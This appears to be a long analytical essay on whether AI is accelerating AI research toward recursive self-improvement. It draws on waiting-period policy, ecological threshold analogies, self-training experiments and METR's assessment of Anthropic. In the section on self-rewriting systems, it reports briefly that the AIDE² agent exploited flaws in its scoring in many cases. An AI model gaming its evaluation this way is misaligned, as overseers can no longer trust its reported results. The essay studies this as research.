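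The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will itself wait 14 days. The company has also put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei says the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. This is some evidence that extra time is useful, although a company could also fix such problems without delaying a model.

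Two estimates of the effect come from a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland, who works there, finds that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians of very wide ranges. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate that superintelligence would arrive 126 days later with a 60-day wait and 37 days later with a 14-day wait. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the best AI system already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one they are waiting for.

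Postponing a training run has even less effect. Lifland estimates that delaying pretraining by six weeks while other research continues would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Most of the feedback loop keeps running during a pause in training, whereas a waiting period temporarily keeps each new model out of the loop.

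Several critics think 14 days is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) makes what he calls the optimistic assumption that a takeoff would pass through six more generations of Anthropic's models. Six waits of 14 days total only 12 weeks. Lifland welcomes the waiting period but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate that agreement.

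David Sacks, a White House adviser, objects on different grounds. He calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he had earlier argued that the laboratories should slow down without asking for anything in return. Sacks wanted product liability, rather than government approval, to discipline AI companies.

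The objection is about who gains from the rules, so it could be right even if waiting periods work as Amodei hopes. The waiting period would mainly slow the leading companies, since it applies to models at the frontier. Compulsory audits and government power to block a release would more plausibly burden smaller competitors. But if a company waits voluntarily, as Sacks prefers, its competitors can carry on and it may lose its lead.

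### Slower feedback is still feedback

Amodei describes the waiting period as "a control rod" for the loop in which AI automates AI research. In a reactor, a control rod absorbs neutrons, so each neutron leads to fewer new ones and the chain reaction can stop. A waiting period makes each round of the loop longer, as the late neutrons did in the Chicago pile, but doesn't change the strength of the feedback.

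In Burtsev's model, a waiting period lengthens the delay between an improvement and its effect on research but does not change the reproduction number R. Suppose R is 2 and the delay is six months. One laboratory's small lead over another then takes at least six months to double. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, if it adds fully to the delay, raises that minimum to eight or nine months, but the lead still grows because R is still 2.

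By contrast, a permanent rule that kept half of AI's potential help from reaching the next system would halve χ, the share that survives development, and so halve R. Burtsev's scenario with a = 6 would become the one with a = 3. Its peak R would drop from 2.11 to 1.06, and superintelligence would take about 25 years instead of 11. In this model, people can undo the crossing of the feedback threshold, but Burtsev notes that AI keeps the capability it has already gained when R falls back below 1.

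A wait doesn't move the level threshold in the worked example either. At the balance point of S = 25, software is neither improving nor getting worse, so an older model is as useful as the newest one. The wait matters only when S is changing. At S = 100, growth would be a little over 20 per cent per unit of time, instead of 40, if research always relied on AI from one unit earlier.

Waiting periods could still provide some evidence about reversibility. If growth resumes at its old rate when a restriction ends, the restriction only delayed progress. If progress speeds up beyond its old rate, an overhang had built up. If progress stays stalled after staff, chips and permission return to normal, that would suggest hysteresis. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a weak test, because a laboratory above a threshold would also recover from such a brief interruption. In the worked example, it could recover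 from losing half its AI labour for five units of time.

### How ecologists use a threshold

People who manage invasive species sometimes deliberately push a population below its threshold. In *The Allee effect, stochastic dynamics and the eradication of alien species*, Liebhold and Bascompte (2003) argued that eradication doesn't require removing every animal. If a population becomes sparse enough, an Allee effect and bad luck can drive it extinct.

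Liebhold and Bascompte's example was the spongy moth, then called the gypsy moth, which has been spreading through North American forests since 1869. They fitted a model to records of isolated colonies and simulated treatments of different strengths. They found that killing more than 80 per cent of the moths would easily eradicate a fairly small colony. Killing the same percentage of a large colony could leave it above its threshold, just as halving b reverses growth at S = 100 but not at S = 200.

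Managers can also raise the threshold instead of killing animals. *Exploiting Allee effects for managing biological invasions* (Tobin, Berec and Liebhold, 2011) describes ways to strengthen an existing Allee effect or create a new one. *Optimizing strategies for slowing the spread of invasive species* explains how this works for the spongy moth. Workers scatter flakes that smell like females, and males waste time following the scent. If males search independently and an average of two would find each female, about 14 per cent of females go unmated. Flakes that cut the average to 0.5 raise that share to 61 per cent. In a dense colony, the same flakes would cut the average from 20 to 5, leaving fewer than 1 per cent of females unmated.

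The US programme therefore uses this method mainly against sparse, isolated colonies ahead of the main invasion. *Efficacies and Second-Year Effects of SPLAT GM™ and SPLAT GM™ Organic Formulations* reports that the programme has cut the moth's spread from about 21 kilometres a year to less than 4. Invasive mammals are harder to eradicate. *Can a Mate‐Finding Allee Effect Be Elicited to Help Eradicate Invasive Mammals?* points out that some breed quickly and avoid unfamiliar objects, so it is hard to reach every animal that could reproduce.

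AI would be harder still to push below a threshold. Killing moths immediately lowers their numbers, but taking away chips leaves the software unchanged. A laboratory that lost its methods could recover many of them from published papers, openly available models and staff hired from competitors, much as a moth colony can be replenished by new moths arriving every summer.

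## Do weak AI systems stall and strong ones climb when they improve themselves?

An ecologist could test for a critical population size by releasing groups of 5, 10, 20 and 40 animals into identical habitats. The nearest equivalent in AI is to run the same self-improvement loop with several language models of different ability. In some of these experiments, the weaker models get worse while the stronger ones improve. But the models usually differ in more than their starting ability, much as if the ecologist had released a different species into each habitat.

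### One loop, three models

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, wrote a short program, called an improver, that sends code to a language model, requests better versions and returns the highest-scoring one. They had the program improve its own code, then had each new version do the same. They scored each version by how well it improved solutions to a puzzle. The puzzle was to find a hidden rule in strings of bits when some of the examples are wrong.

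The average score rose over three rounds with OpenAI's GPT-4 but fell with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Only three of the 25 runs with GPT-3.5 produced an improvement of at least 3 per cent.

GPT-3.5 failed because it damaged the improver, not because it started lower. The original improver scored 65 per cent with GPT-3.5 and 61 per cent with GPT-4, whose more elaborate solutions ran out of time more often. One of GPT-3.5's strategies was to replace random pieces of text in the code, which did little harm to a short puzzle solution but ruined the improver, a longer program. In other runs it produced an improver that returned its input unchanged, and progress stopped.

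The decline also depended on the loop's rule that each new version replaced the last, even if it was worse. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that one bad revision can lead to further deterioration. A loop that kept the better of the two versions would have stalled instead.

The language model also stayed the same within each run. The improver's growth curve differed between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, but every run began from the same program. Finding a threshold in the improver's starting level would require showing that, with the same model, the loop fails from a poor improver and succeeds from a good one.

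### Can a model recognise its own best answers?

Loops that retrain the model bear more directly on the question. Typically, a model writes many answers and marks them itself, and developers then train it on the answers it approved. This can help only if the approved answers are better on average than the full set. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured this difference in *Mind the Gap* and called it the generation-verification gap. If a model gets 40 per cent of its answers right, and 52 per cent of those it approves are right, the gap is 12 points. The relative gap divides this by the room for improvement. On a single question with those figures, the room for improvement is 60 points, so the relative gap is 12/60, or 20 per cent.

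They tested several families of open models, mainly on mathematics problems, and collected 128 answers to each question. With nearly every marking method, the gap was zero or negative for the models with the least pretraining, including a Qwen-2 model with half a billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns) and a Llama-2 model with seven billion. With the more reliable methods, the relative gap grew steadily with the amount of computing used in pretraining.

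This looks like a threshold, but its position depends on the marking method and the task. In one comparison, the half-billion-parameter model gained 3.4 points when it marked answers as correct or incorrect, and 0.2 points when it had to explain its verdict first. On general-knowledge questions, every Qwen-2 model gained less than one point, probably because checking a fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it. On small sudoku puzzles, only the largest models gained.

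| Size of Qwen-2 model (parameters) | Puzzles solved | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.7% | −0.1 points |
| 1.5 billion | 0.6% | 0.0 points |
| 7 billion | 2.1% | −0.1 points |
| 72 billion | 8.8% | 17.0 points |

The smaller models gain nothing here from marking their own answers, but they lose almost nothing, whereas a population below its critical size shrinks. The jump between 7 and 72 billion parameters may also be less sudden than it looks, because the comparison includes no Qwen-2 model between those sizes.

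A strong Allee effect also predicts that systems above the threshold will keep growing. Song and colleagues repeated the loop with four Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, and the gap almost vanished within two or three rounds, at a similar pace in all four. One likely reason is that better models make subtler mistakes. When one model marked another's answers, the gap was larger for more capable markers and smaller for more capable writers.

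The models' answers also became less varied. After retraining, the 7-billion-parameter model solved more problems than before when it had a few attempts at each, but fewer when it had many. A shortage of new information would explain the plateau just as well as a lack of introspection, which is the cause Zhang and colleagues suspect.

*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) distinguishes between amplifying and compounding. A self-training loop amplifies if it helps a model quickly find solutions it could already find with enough attempts. It compounds if the gains accelerate, or if the model starts to solve problems that the original could not solve even with a very large number of attempts. In the paper's experiments, the original model overtook the trained one in every training run once both had enough attempts, so the loop had only amplified.

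*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports a "capability threshold". A model with one billion parameters often made correct solutions incorrect when it revised them. Models with 12 billion or more came closer to the results of training with the true answers. A model with four billion parameters learned to solve logic puzzles about two or three people but could not teach itself to solve those about six to eight. The paper also cites studies in which models with as few as 1.5 billion parameters improved, and suggests that the result depends heavily on the task and the model family.

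### Two models with the same starting score

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) compared two models with three billion parameters each, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.2. They trained both on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to a correct answer. Both models began with similarly low scores, but after 250 training steps Qwen solved about 60 per cent of the puzzles and Llama about 30 per cent.

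Qwen already tended to check its results and to abandon approaches that were failing, while Llama rarely did either. When Gandhi and colleagues gave Llama worked examples of these habits before the same training, it matched Qwen. Examples with wrong final answers worked equally well, as long as they showed the habits. Placeholder text of the same length did not help, leaving Llama's score at 30 to 35 per cent.

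A threshold in the starting score cannot explain why the models diverged, because their scores were about the same. Llama also improved, but less. The paper's explanation is that reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that a model already shows in some of its successful attempts. Similarly, a species cannot multiply on an island it has never reached, but that does not mean it has a critical population size, since one pair of founders might be enough. The experiment varied the kind of worked example but not the number, so it leaves open whether the habits must reach some minimum frequency before they spread.

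### When errors accumulate

In Countdown, a program can check every answer. If nothing checks the answers, repeated training on a model's own output can lead to model collapse, in strong models as well as weak ones. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published the best-known demonstration in *Nature* in 2024. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, summarises their finding that the models lose the rare cases in their data and eventually degenerate.

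Rare cases disappear by chance. Suppose 1 per cent of sentences use an unusual construction, and a model reproduces this share perfectly. A sample of 100 of its sentences will contain no example 37 per cent of the time, and a model that learns only from that sample cannot recover the construction. Errors also add up, because each model learns the previous one's mistakes as if they were correct.

Keeping all the earlier data, including the original human data, can hold these errors within a bound. A "model" that only estimates an average shows how. Suppose every generation produces a data set of the same size, and random sampling gives each data set's average an error with variance s. If each generation learns only from the newest data set, the errors pile up and the variance after n generations is ns. If it learns from all the data so far, the newest data set makes up only 1/n of the total.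 Its error then moves the estimate by only 1/n as much and adds s/n² to the variance. The total is

s(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

which never exceeds 1.65s. After 100 generations the variance is 100s without the old data and about 1.63s with it. In 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a bound of this kind for linear regression, and found the same contrast when they trained language and image models.

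New errors still arise, but the old data keep pulling the model back towards the truth. They work a little like the immigrants that protect a small population. How much outside information a loop needs is still an open problem, according to the survey by Chen and colleagues.

### A proved threshold in the quality of checking

Developers can also filter a model's output before they train on it. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, proved how good the filter must be in a simple case where every item has one of two labels. Let p be the share of items that the first model labels wrongly. The filter keeps a correct item with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ. Correct items then make up (1 − p)φ of the original data and wrong ones make up pψ. With unlimited data, the new model is perfect if the correct items outnumber the wrong ones, which means

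p < 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

If p is above this value, the new model gets everything wrong. This critical error rate is 50 per cent without a filter and 67 per cent with a filter that keeps wrong items half as often as correct ones.

For a given filter, this is a real level threshold. A model with an error rate of 66 per cent produces a perfect successor, but at 67 per cent the successor is useless. These extreme outcomes depend on unlimited data and on there being only two labels, which makes all the wrong answers to a question the same.

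Feng and colleagues then tried a harder task, calculating the eigenvalues of a matrix. Their first model was accurate to within 1 per cent on about a fifth of the matrices. A new model trained on 10 million of its unfiltered answers did worse than the first. With a perfect filter, accuracy nearly doubled. The new model matched the first when the filter let through about 54 per cent of the wrong answers. The formula puts this limit at only 25 per cent for an error rate of 80 per cent. A weaker filter was probably enough in the real task because wrong numerical answers differ from each other, so no single wrong answer becomes more common than the right one.

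A more capable model is not always a better filter. When Llama-2 wrote news summaries, training on the ones it rated most likely gave better results than the original model. Training on summaries selected by the stronger Llama-3 was little better than training on a random selection. A threshold in how well a model checks outputs is therefore not the same as a threshold in its general ability.

### A loop that marks its own work

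A small invented example shows when the two coincide. Suppose a model gets a share a of its answers right. A checker approves right answers with probability v and wrong answers with probability 1 − v. The next model copies the share of right answers among those approved, then loses a tenth of it through errors in training:

next a = 0.9 · va / (va + (1 − v)(1 − a))

First let v be fixed, as it would be if the checker were a separate program. With v = 0.6, a model that starts with 30 per cent right rises to 35 and then 40 per cent, and levels off at 70. With v = 0.52, the same model falls to about 29 and then 27 per cent, and keeps falling towards zero. The dividing line, v = 0.526, is a feedback threshold and is the same for every starting score.

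If the model checks its own answers and gets better at checking as it improves, with v = 0.5 + 0.3a, the loop has a level threshold at 9.8 per cent.

| Start | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% right | about 3% | about 1% |
| 15% right | about 35% | about 85% |

This is a strong Allee effect, and it is easy to remove. If the developers keep the old model whenever the new one is worse, the weaker model stays at 5 per cent. If training on human-written answers also helps each new model get one more question in 300 right, the threshold disappears and even the weakest model improves. An answer key has a similar effect, because v no longer depends on how good the model is.

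A little outside help seems to matter in practice too. The survey by Chen and colleagues describes an experiment called Mirror Loop, in which models from three companies criticised and rewrote their own work for ten rounds. The amount that changed from one draft to the next fell by 55 per cent. A single outside check in the third round made the drafts change more again.

But reliable checking does not guarantee steady progress. The same survey describes training runs on coding tasks in which accuracy rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero, even though there were no errors in how the tests graded the answers. These reversals began after the model had improved, so a low starting level cannot explain them.

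### Systems that rewrite their own software

Most of the best-known recent systems change the software around the language model, not the model itself. This software controls what goes into each prompt, which tools the model can use and which attempts are kept.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, built by Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia, rewrites its own code and keeps an archive of earlier versions to build on. In autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent edits a script for training a small language model and keeps each change that improves one test score. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a review on a personal website, describes both systems. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents AIDE², Weco AI's system for rewriting the code of a research agent. A-Evolve-Training, which the survey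 by Chen and colleagues covers, ran the later stages of a language model's training with no human involvement.

| System | Result | Underlying model |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | From 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software faults | Unchanged |
| autoresearch | About 20 useful changes in 700 attempts; 11 per cent less training time | Agent's model unchanged; small model trains faster |
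| AIDE² | Seven accepted rewrites in 99 attempts; score up from 0.703 to 0.778 | Unchanged |
| A-Evolve-Training | A score of 0.86 after four rounds, against 0.87 for the best human entry | A 30-billion-parameter model improved |

All four made progress, but none of these results shows that gains compound. In autoresearch, for instance, the agent speeds up the training of a separate, small model, so a better training script does not make the agent a better researcher. People set the goal for A-Evolve-Training, although the system detected that its own test score was rising while an outside score was not, and changed its search accordingly.

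AIDE² gives the most detail. Its accepted rewrites came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, which shows no sign of acceleration. The number of accepted rewrites is also weak evidence of improvement, because chance alone could produce about as many. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, calculate how many rewrites would appear to be improvements if none were better than the original and the scores differed only by chance. The second score has a one in two chance of being the highest so far, the third one in three, and so on, which gives an average of 4.2 apparent improvements over 99 attempts. AIDE² accepted seven rewrites in its main run and two and four in its other two complete runs, an average of 4.3.

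The gains were nonetheless real, because they carried over to tasks not used in the selection. The final agent matched or beat Weco's human-designed agent on all four outside benchmarks. One of these, weather forecasting, was unlike any of the selection tasks. The agent also exploited flaws in its scoring in 32 per cent of cases, down from 55 per cent at the start.

But the human-designed agent, not the improved ones, proposed every rewrite in the eight-day run. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran what they call an ignition test, in which the agent from step 47 improved a copy of itself while the human-designed agent worked on an identical copy. After three runs each, the average score was 0.780 for the self-improved agent and 0.782 for the other. The self-improved agent got close to its final score in about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the other, but the runs varied so much that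 the researchers call the result inconclusive.

### Does the improver itself get better?

The ignition test addresses a problem with nearly all of this evidence. In most loops, the system being improved and its skill at making improvements change at the same time. Suppose any improver adds 0.1 points to system A and 0.8 points to system B. A loop that goes from A to B will seem to have become eight times better at making improvements, even though B was just easier to improve. To measure the change in skill separately, researchers have to start an old and a new improver from the same system with the same budget.

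Chen and colleagues audited 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Only 22 per cent ran the whole loop at least twice and tested the results independently. Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver, four made the comparison just described. Three found that the newer improver did better, and the fourth, the Self-Taught Optimizer, had mixed results.

The clearest figures come from MetaRSI, one of those three, in which the original improver added 4.9 points to a copy of the system and the updated improver added 7.2. This is good evidence that AI can improve the process of improvement, but it covers only one step. Compounding would require the advantage to keep growing from one improver to the next. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) argues from a comparison of 22 fields that loops appear where a machine can check the results, rather than where models are most capable.

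There is also some evidence that weaker systems gain more. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes HarnessX, which rewrites the software around a model and raised scores by 14.5 per cent on average. The gains were largest where the original model did worst, probably because stronger models could already work around the software's faults. This is the opposite of positive density dependence. But the gains were measured on the same tasks HarnessX had used to make the changes, so they may not carry over to other tasks.

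### From a loop to a laboratory

Most of the failures in these experiments are specific to a task. Small models could not teach themselves sudoku, Llama-3.2 lacked useful habits for Countdown, and models of every size tested failed on general-knowledge questions. If there were a single critical level of capability, it should not vary so much between tasks.

The evidence is better for feedback thresholds than for level thresholds. Whether a self-improvement loop makes progress depends on how well the grader can tell good work from bad. Even the largest models that Song and colleagues retrained soon stopped improving when they repeatedly graded their own work, because their feedback was too weak to sustain the gains. Level thresholds appear in Feng and colleagues' proof and in the invented example, but I know of no self-improvement experiment that started one model at several levels of ability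 and found that it declined from the lower ones.

A laboratory also lacks most of the conditions that made weak systems decline. It keeps its old models and data, it can test code by running it, and its staff bring in new information every day.

Weak AI could still do some harm there. If it writes changes faster than the staff can check them, more wrong ones get through, which raises ψ in Feng and colleagues' formula. But the staff could respond by using it less or not at all.

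The plateaus are also hard to apply to a laboratory. Song and colleagues retrained their models for a few rounds without new information, and AIDE² used the same language models throughout. A laboratory gathers new data, trains larger models and can use its improved tools to build the next one. Each new model could restart a loop that had levelled off, so a company's progress might continue or speed up even if each loop soon stops producing gains.

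## Do frontier laboratories show growth that speeds up with capability?

METR studied Anthropic from inside the company in 2026. It estimates that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous nineteen months, and that AI itself probably accounts for most of the current speed-up. If both estimates are right, they are the best evidence so far of positive density dependence in a real laboratory.

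A laboratory can also speed up because it hires more people or buys more chips. Isolating the effect of better software would require holding human labour and computing fixed, which no frontier laboratory does. The next best test is whether staff and computing kept growing at their old rates while progress sped up. If AI does none of the research and ideas get harder to find, a staff growing at a constant rate makes the software level grow at a constant rate too. A lasting rise in that rate then requires another cause, such as AI labour or a faster build-up of chips.

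### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of two and a half people working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

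Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Outsiders therefore can't check much of the reasoning behind the published conclusions. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

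The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On Epoch's index, doubling the training compute adds about 4.5 points, so points per year measure a proportional growth rate. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR includes models from all developers, the estimate drops to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible reasons for the drop, which are that the figures for Anthropic's earlier models may be too low or that other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. All these estimates are above 1, but an acceleration of 1.1 would hardly matter.

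The obvious alternative explanation was growth in training compute, because a larger training run raises a model's score even if the algorithms stay the same. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR checked Anthropic's data and is confident that training compute did not grow fast enough to explain the acceleration. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a commenter who redrew METR's graph puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, which makes the earlier one about 15. If AECI has the same scale as Epoch's index and better algorithms gave a threefold gain every year, a rough calculation shows that training compute would have had to grow nearly thirtyfold in the past year, compared with about 3.5-fold a year under the earlier trend.

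Hiring does not explain the acceleration either. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that Anthropic's human workforce is still growing at roughly its old rate. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors played a larger part when it began in late 2025.

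### Computing for experiments

Laboratories use computing to test ideas as well as to train models. If AI lets researchers produce and code more ideas, a laboratory has a strong reason to add computing to test them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that accounting for this extra computing reduces AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration to less than half.

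He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45, where computing means the chips that run experiments. If AI increases effective labour and Anthropic increases experimental computing by the same factor, labour accounts for 55 per cent of the gain and computing for 45 per cent. Applying this split to METR's 80 per cent attributes 44 per cent of the acceleration to AI and 36 per cent to computing, and leaves 20 per cent unexplained.

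This objection bears directly on the test for positive density dependence, which depends on what would have happened without the extra chips. Suppose that, at the old pace, better algorithms supplied 60 per cent of Anthropic's progress and training computing supplied the rest. Doubling the overall pace would then require algorithmic progress to be 2.7 times as fast, which in Tadepalli's model takes 2.7 times the labour and 2.7 times the experimental computing. With computing back on its old path, the same help from AI would still make algorithmic progress 1.7 times as fast, and overall progress would be 1.4 times as fast rather than twice as fast.

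Tadepalli's split also assumes that Anthropic could expand its experimental computing as fast as its effective labour. If chips were too scarce for that, AI contributed a larger share than the split suggests. If revenue from better models paid for the chips, there is still a feedback loop, but it works through the economy rather than through software alone.

Cotra reaches a much higher estimate of AI's help by assuming that computing for experiments did not speed up. If researchers and computing matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so making it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour multiple today may be around ten. Anthropic staff informally report a twelvefold gain from their internal models.

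Such reports probably overstate the gains. In a survey by METR (2026), people said that AI made them about three times as fast but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, thought even a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview very unlikely. If progress has doubled but the gain in labour was less than tenfold, computing must account for more of the increase.

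METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is one of its most important conclusions and one of the hardest to check, because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

### Anthropic's warning line

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra, the company crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators.

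METR published a companion study on the same day as its assessment. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, and finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning line. Anthropic has since told prospective investors that it may be about to meet the threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra thinks it already has.

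The company uses the factor of two to decide when to take more precautions. It is not a level threshold like the critical size of an animal population, because the growth equation is the same at a pace of 1.97 as at 2.03. A laboratory could also cross the line because of a single advance and then slow down again.

### A step or a rising pace?

One year of fast growth fits several patterns. The table starts from the two trends at Anthropic and gives the yearly gains in index points. The figures for later years are invented.

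| Pattern | Earlier pace | Past year | Next year | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary surge | 15 | 29 | 15 | 15 |
| New steady pace | 15 | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| Pace that keeps rising | 15 | 29 | 55 | 105 |

Only the last row shows self-sustaining acceleration, and only if the extra growth comes from software. METR's figure of 1.9 compares two average slopes, so it does not show which row Anthropic is in.

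AI could have caused a temporary surge. Suppose a new model triples research labour and later models add nothing more. If doubling research effort doubles the software level, software ends up three times as advanced as it would otherwise have been, a gain of about seven index points. Growth then returns to its old rate because ideas get harder to find. A single increase in research labour of at least eightfold could explain the roughly 14 extra points Anthropic gained in the past year. As Cotra points out, AI's help would have to keep growing to sustain the doubled pace. A second year at 29 points would therefore be stronger evidence of feedback than the first.

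In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have got the same one-off benefit from reasoning training at different times, which would explain their faster progress without AI's help with research. Reasoning training uses reinforcement learning to teach models to work through a problem before answering. The slope for OpenAI's models roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's slope did not change then but roughly doubled in late 2025. Nobody credited the first doubling to AI assistance, because AI agents were still too weak. Progress at the frontier of the whole industry has not doubled in speed twice.

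Reasoning training could well give only a temporary boost. A laboratory can raise its share of the training budget from 1 to 50 per cent, but it cannot repeat that fiftyfold increase. *METR Time Horizons* therefore predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing.

This explanation fits the break in late 2025 well, where METR also sees other causes. It is weaker for the months since, because METR had access to Anthropic's internal data on reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, for reasons that are not public.

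Progress may also have jumped just once, in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that the model may have been unusually large, so later models could return to a slower pace. It also warns that Anthropic may train more heavily for the benchmarks in its own index, and mentions that the writer Ramez Naam had tried to convert the model's score to the public scale. Sceptics are right to ask for that conversion, since a company's own index can show a jump that outside tests do not. METR's lower estimate of 1.4, which uses models from all developers, gives this worry some support.

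But a jump alone does not fit the data. Mowshowitz argues that the public models could fit a single jump at Mythos with no change in pace, but that the unreleased models in METR's graph rule this out. The commenter dprkay found that a jump fits well if the slope afterwards is also 1.63 times as steep as before. This is still a clear acceleration, but the later slope is based on only a few models over a few months.

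### Code, experiments and judgement

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code. Counting code per engineer removes the effect of hiring but not the effect of the growing amount of computing that runs Claude, so the increase reflects both better software and more chips.

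Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. Kwa (2026), of METR, calculates that researchers would still be more than twice as productive if each line were as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. Merged code is also an input to research, and more of it does not guarantee a higher software level.

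One of Anthropic's tests comes closer to a controlled comparison. The company gives each new model the same program for training a small AI model and asks it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The starting code stays the same and no researcher helps, so the improvement comes from the models. But the test has a fixed goal and a simple measure of success, which research often lacks.

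Anthropic argues that progress would compound even if AI never learned to choose good research directions, because people would spend nearly all their time on that small part of the work while AI did the rest. This would speed up research, but the work left to people would again become the bottleneck. If choosing directions is 8 per cent of the work, research can become at most 12.5 times as fast. For the gains to keep compounding, AI has to take over more of the choosing.

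*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this ability on eight open-ended AI research tasks. A model designed the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew the conclusions. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 recruited experts on each task. The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

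*TasteVal* controls for more than any of the company records do. The coding agent is always the same, people take no part in the model's runs, and the score measures results per unit of computing. The test therefore gives good evidence that more capable models are better at research. But it doesn't show that research done by AI produced those models, which also came from larger training runs and larger teams, so it covers only one part of the feedback loop.

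The strength of that link depends on how fast capability was rising. Efficiency that doubles every three months grows sixteenfold in a year. If the index rose 29 points over that year, each point made the models about 10 per cent more efficient, close to Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 9 per cent for research as a whole. If it rose 15 points, the gain was about 20 per cent per point, above the 15 per cent at which they expect growth to accelerate. Choosing experiments is only part of research, so neither figure is enough to show whether the feedback is strong enough to accelerate growth.

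### OpenAI's pretraining record

In November 2026, OpenAI published pretraining loss figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on code from its own codebase. Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower loss is better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. On these trend lines, it fell more in the nine months after February 2026 than in the three years before.

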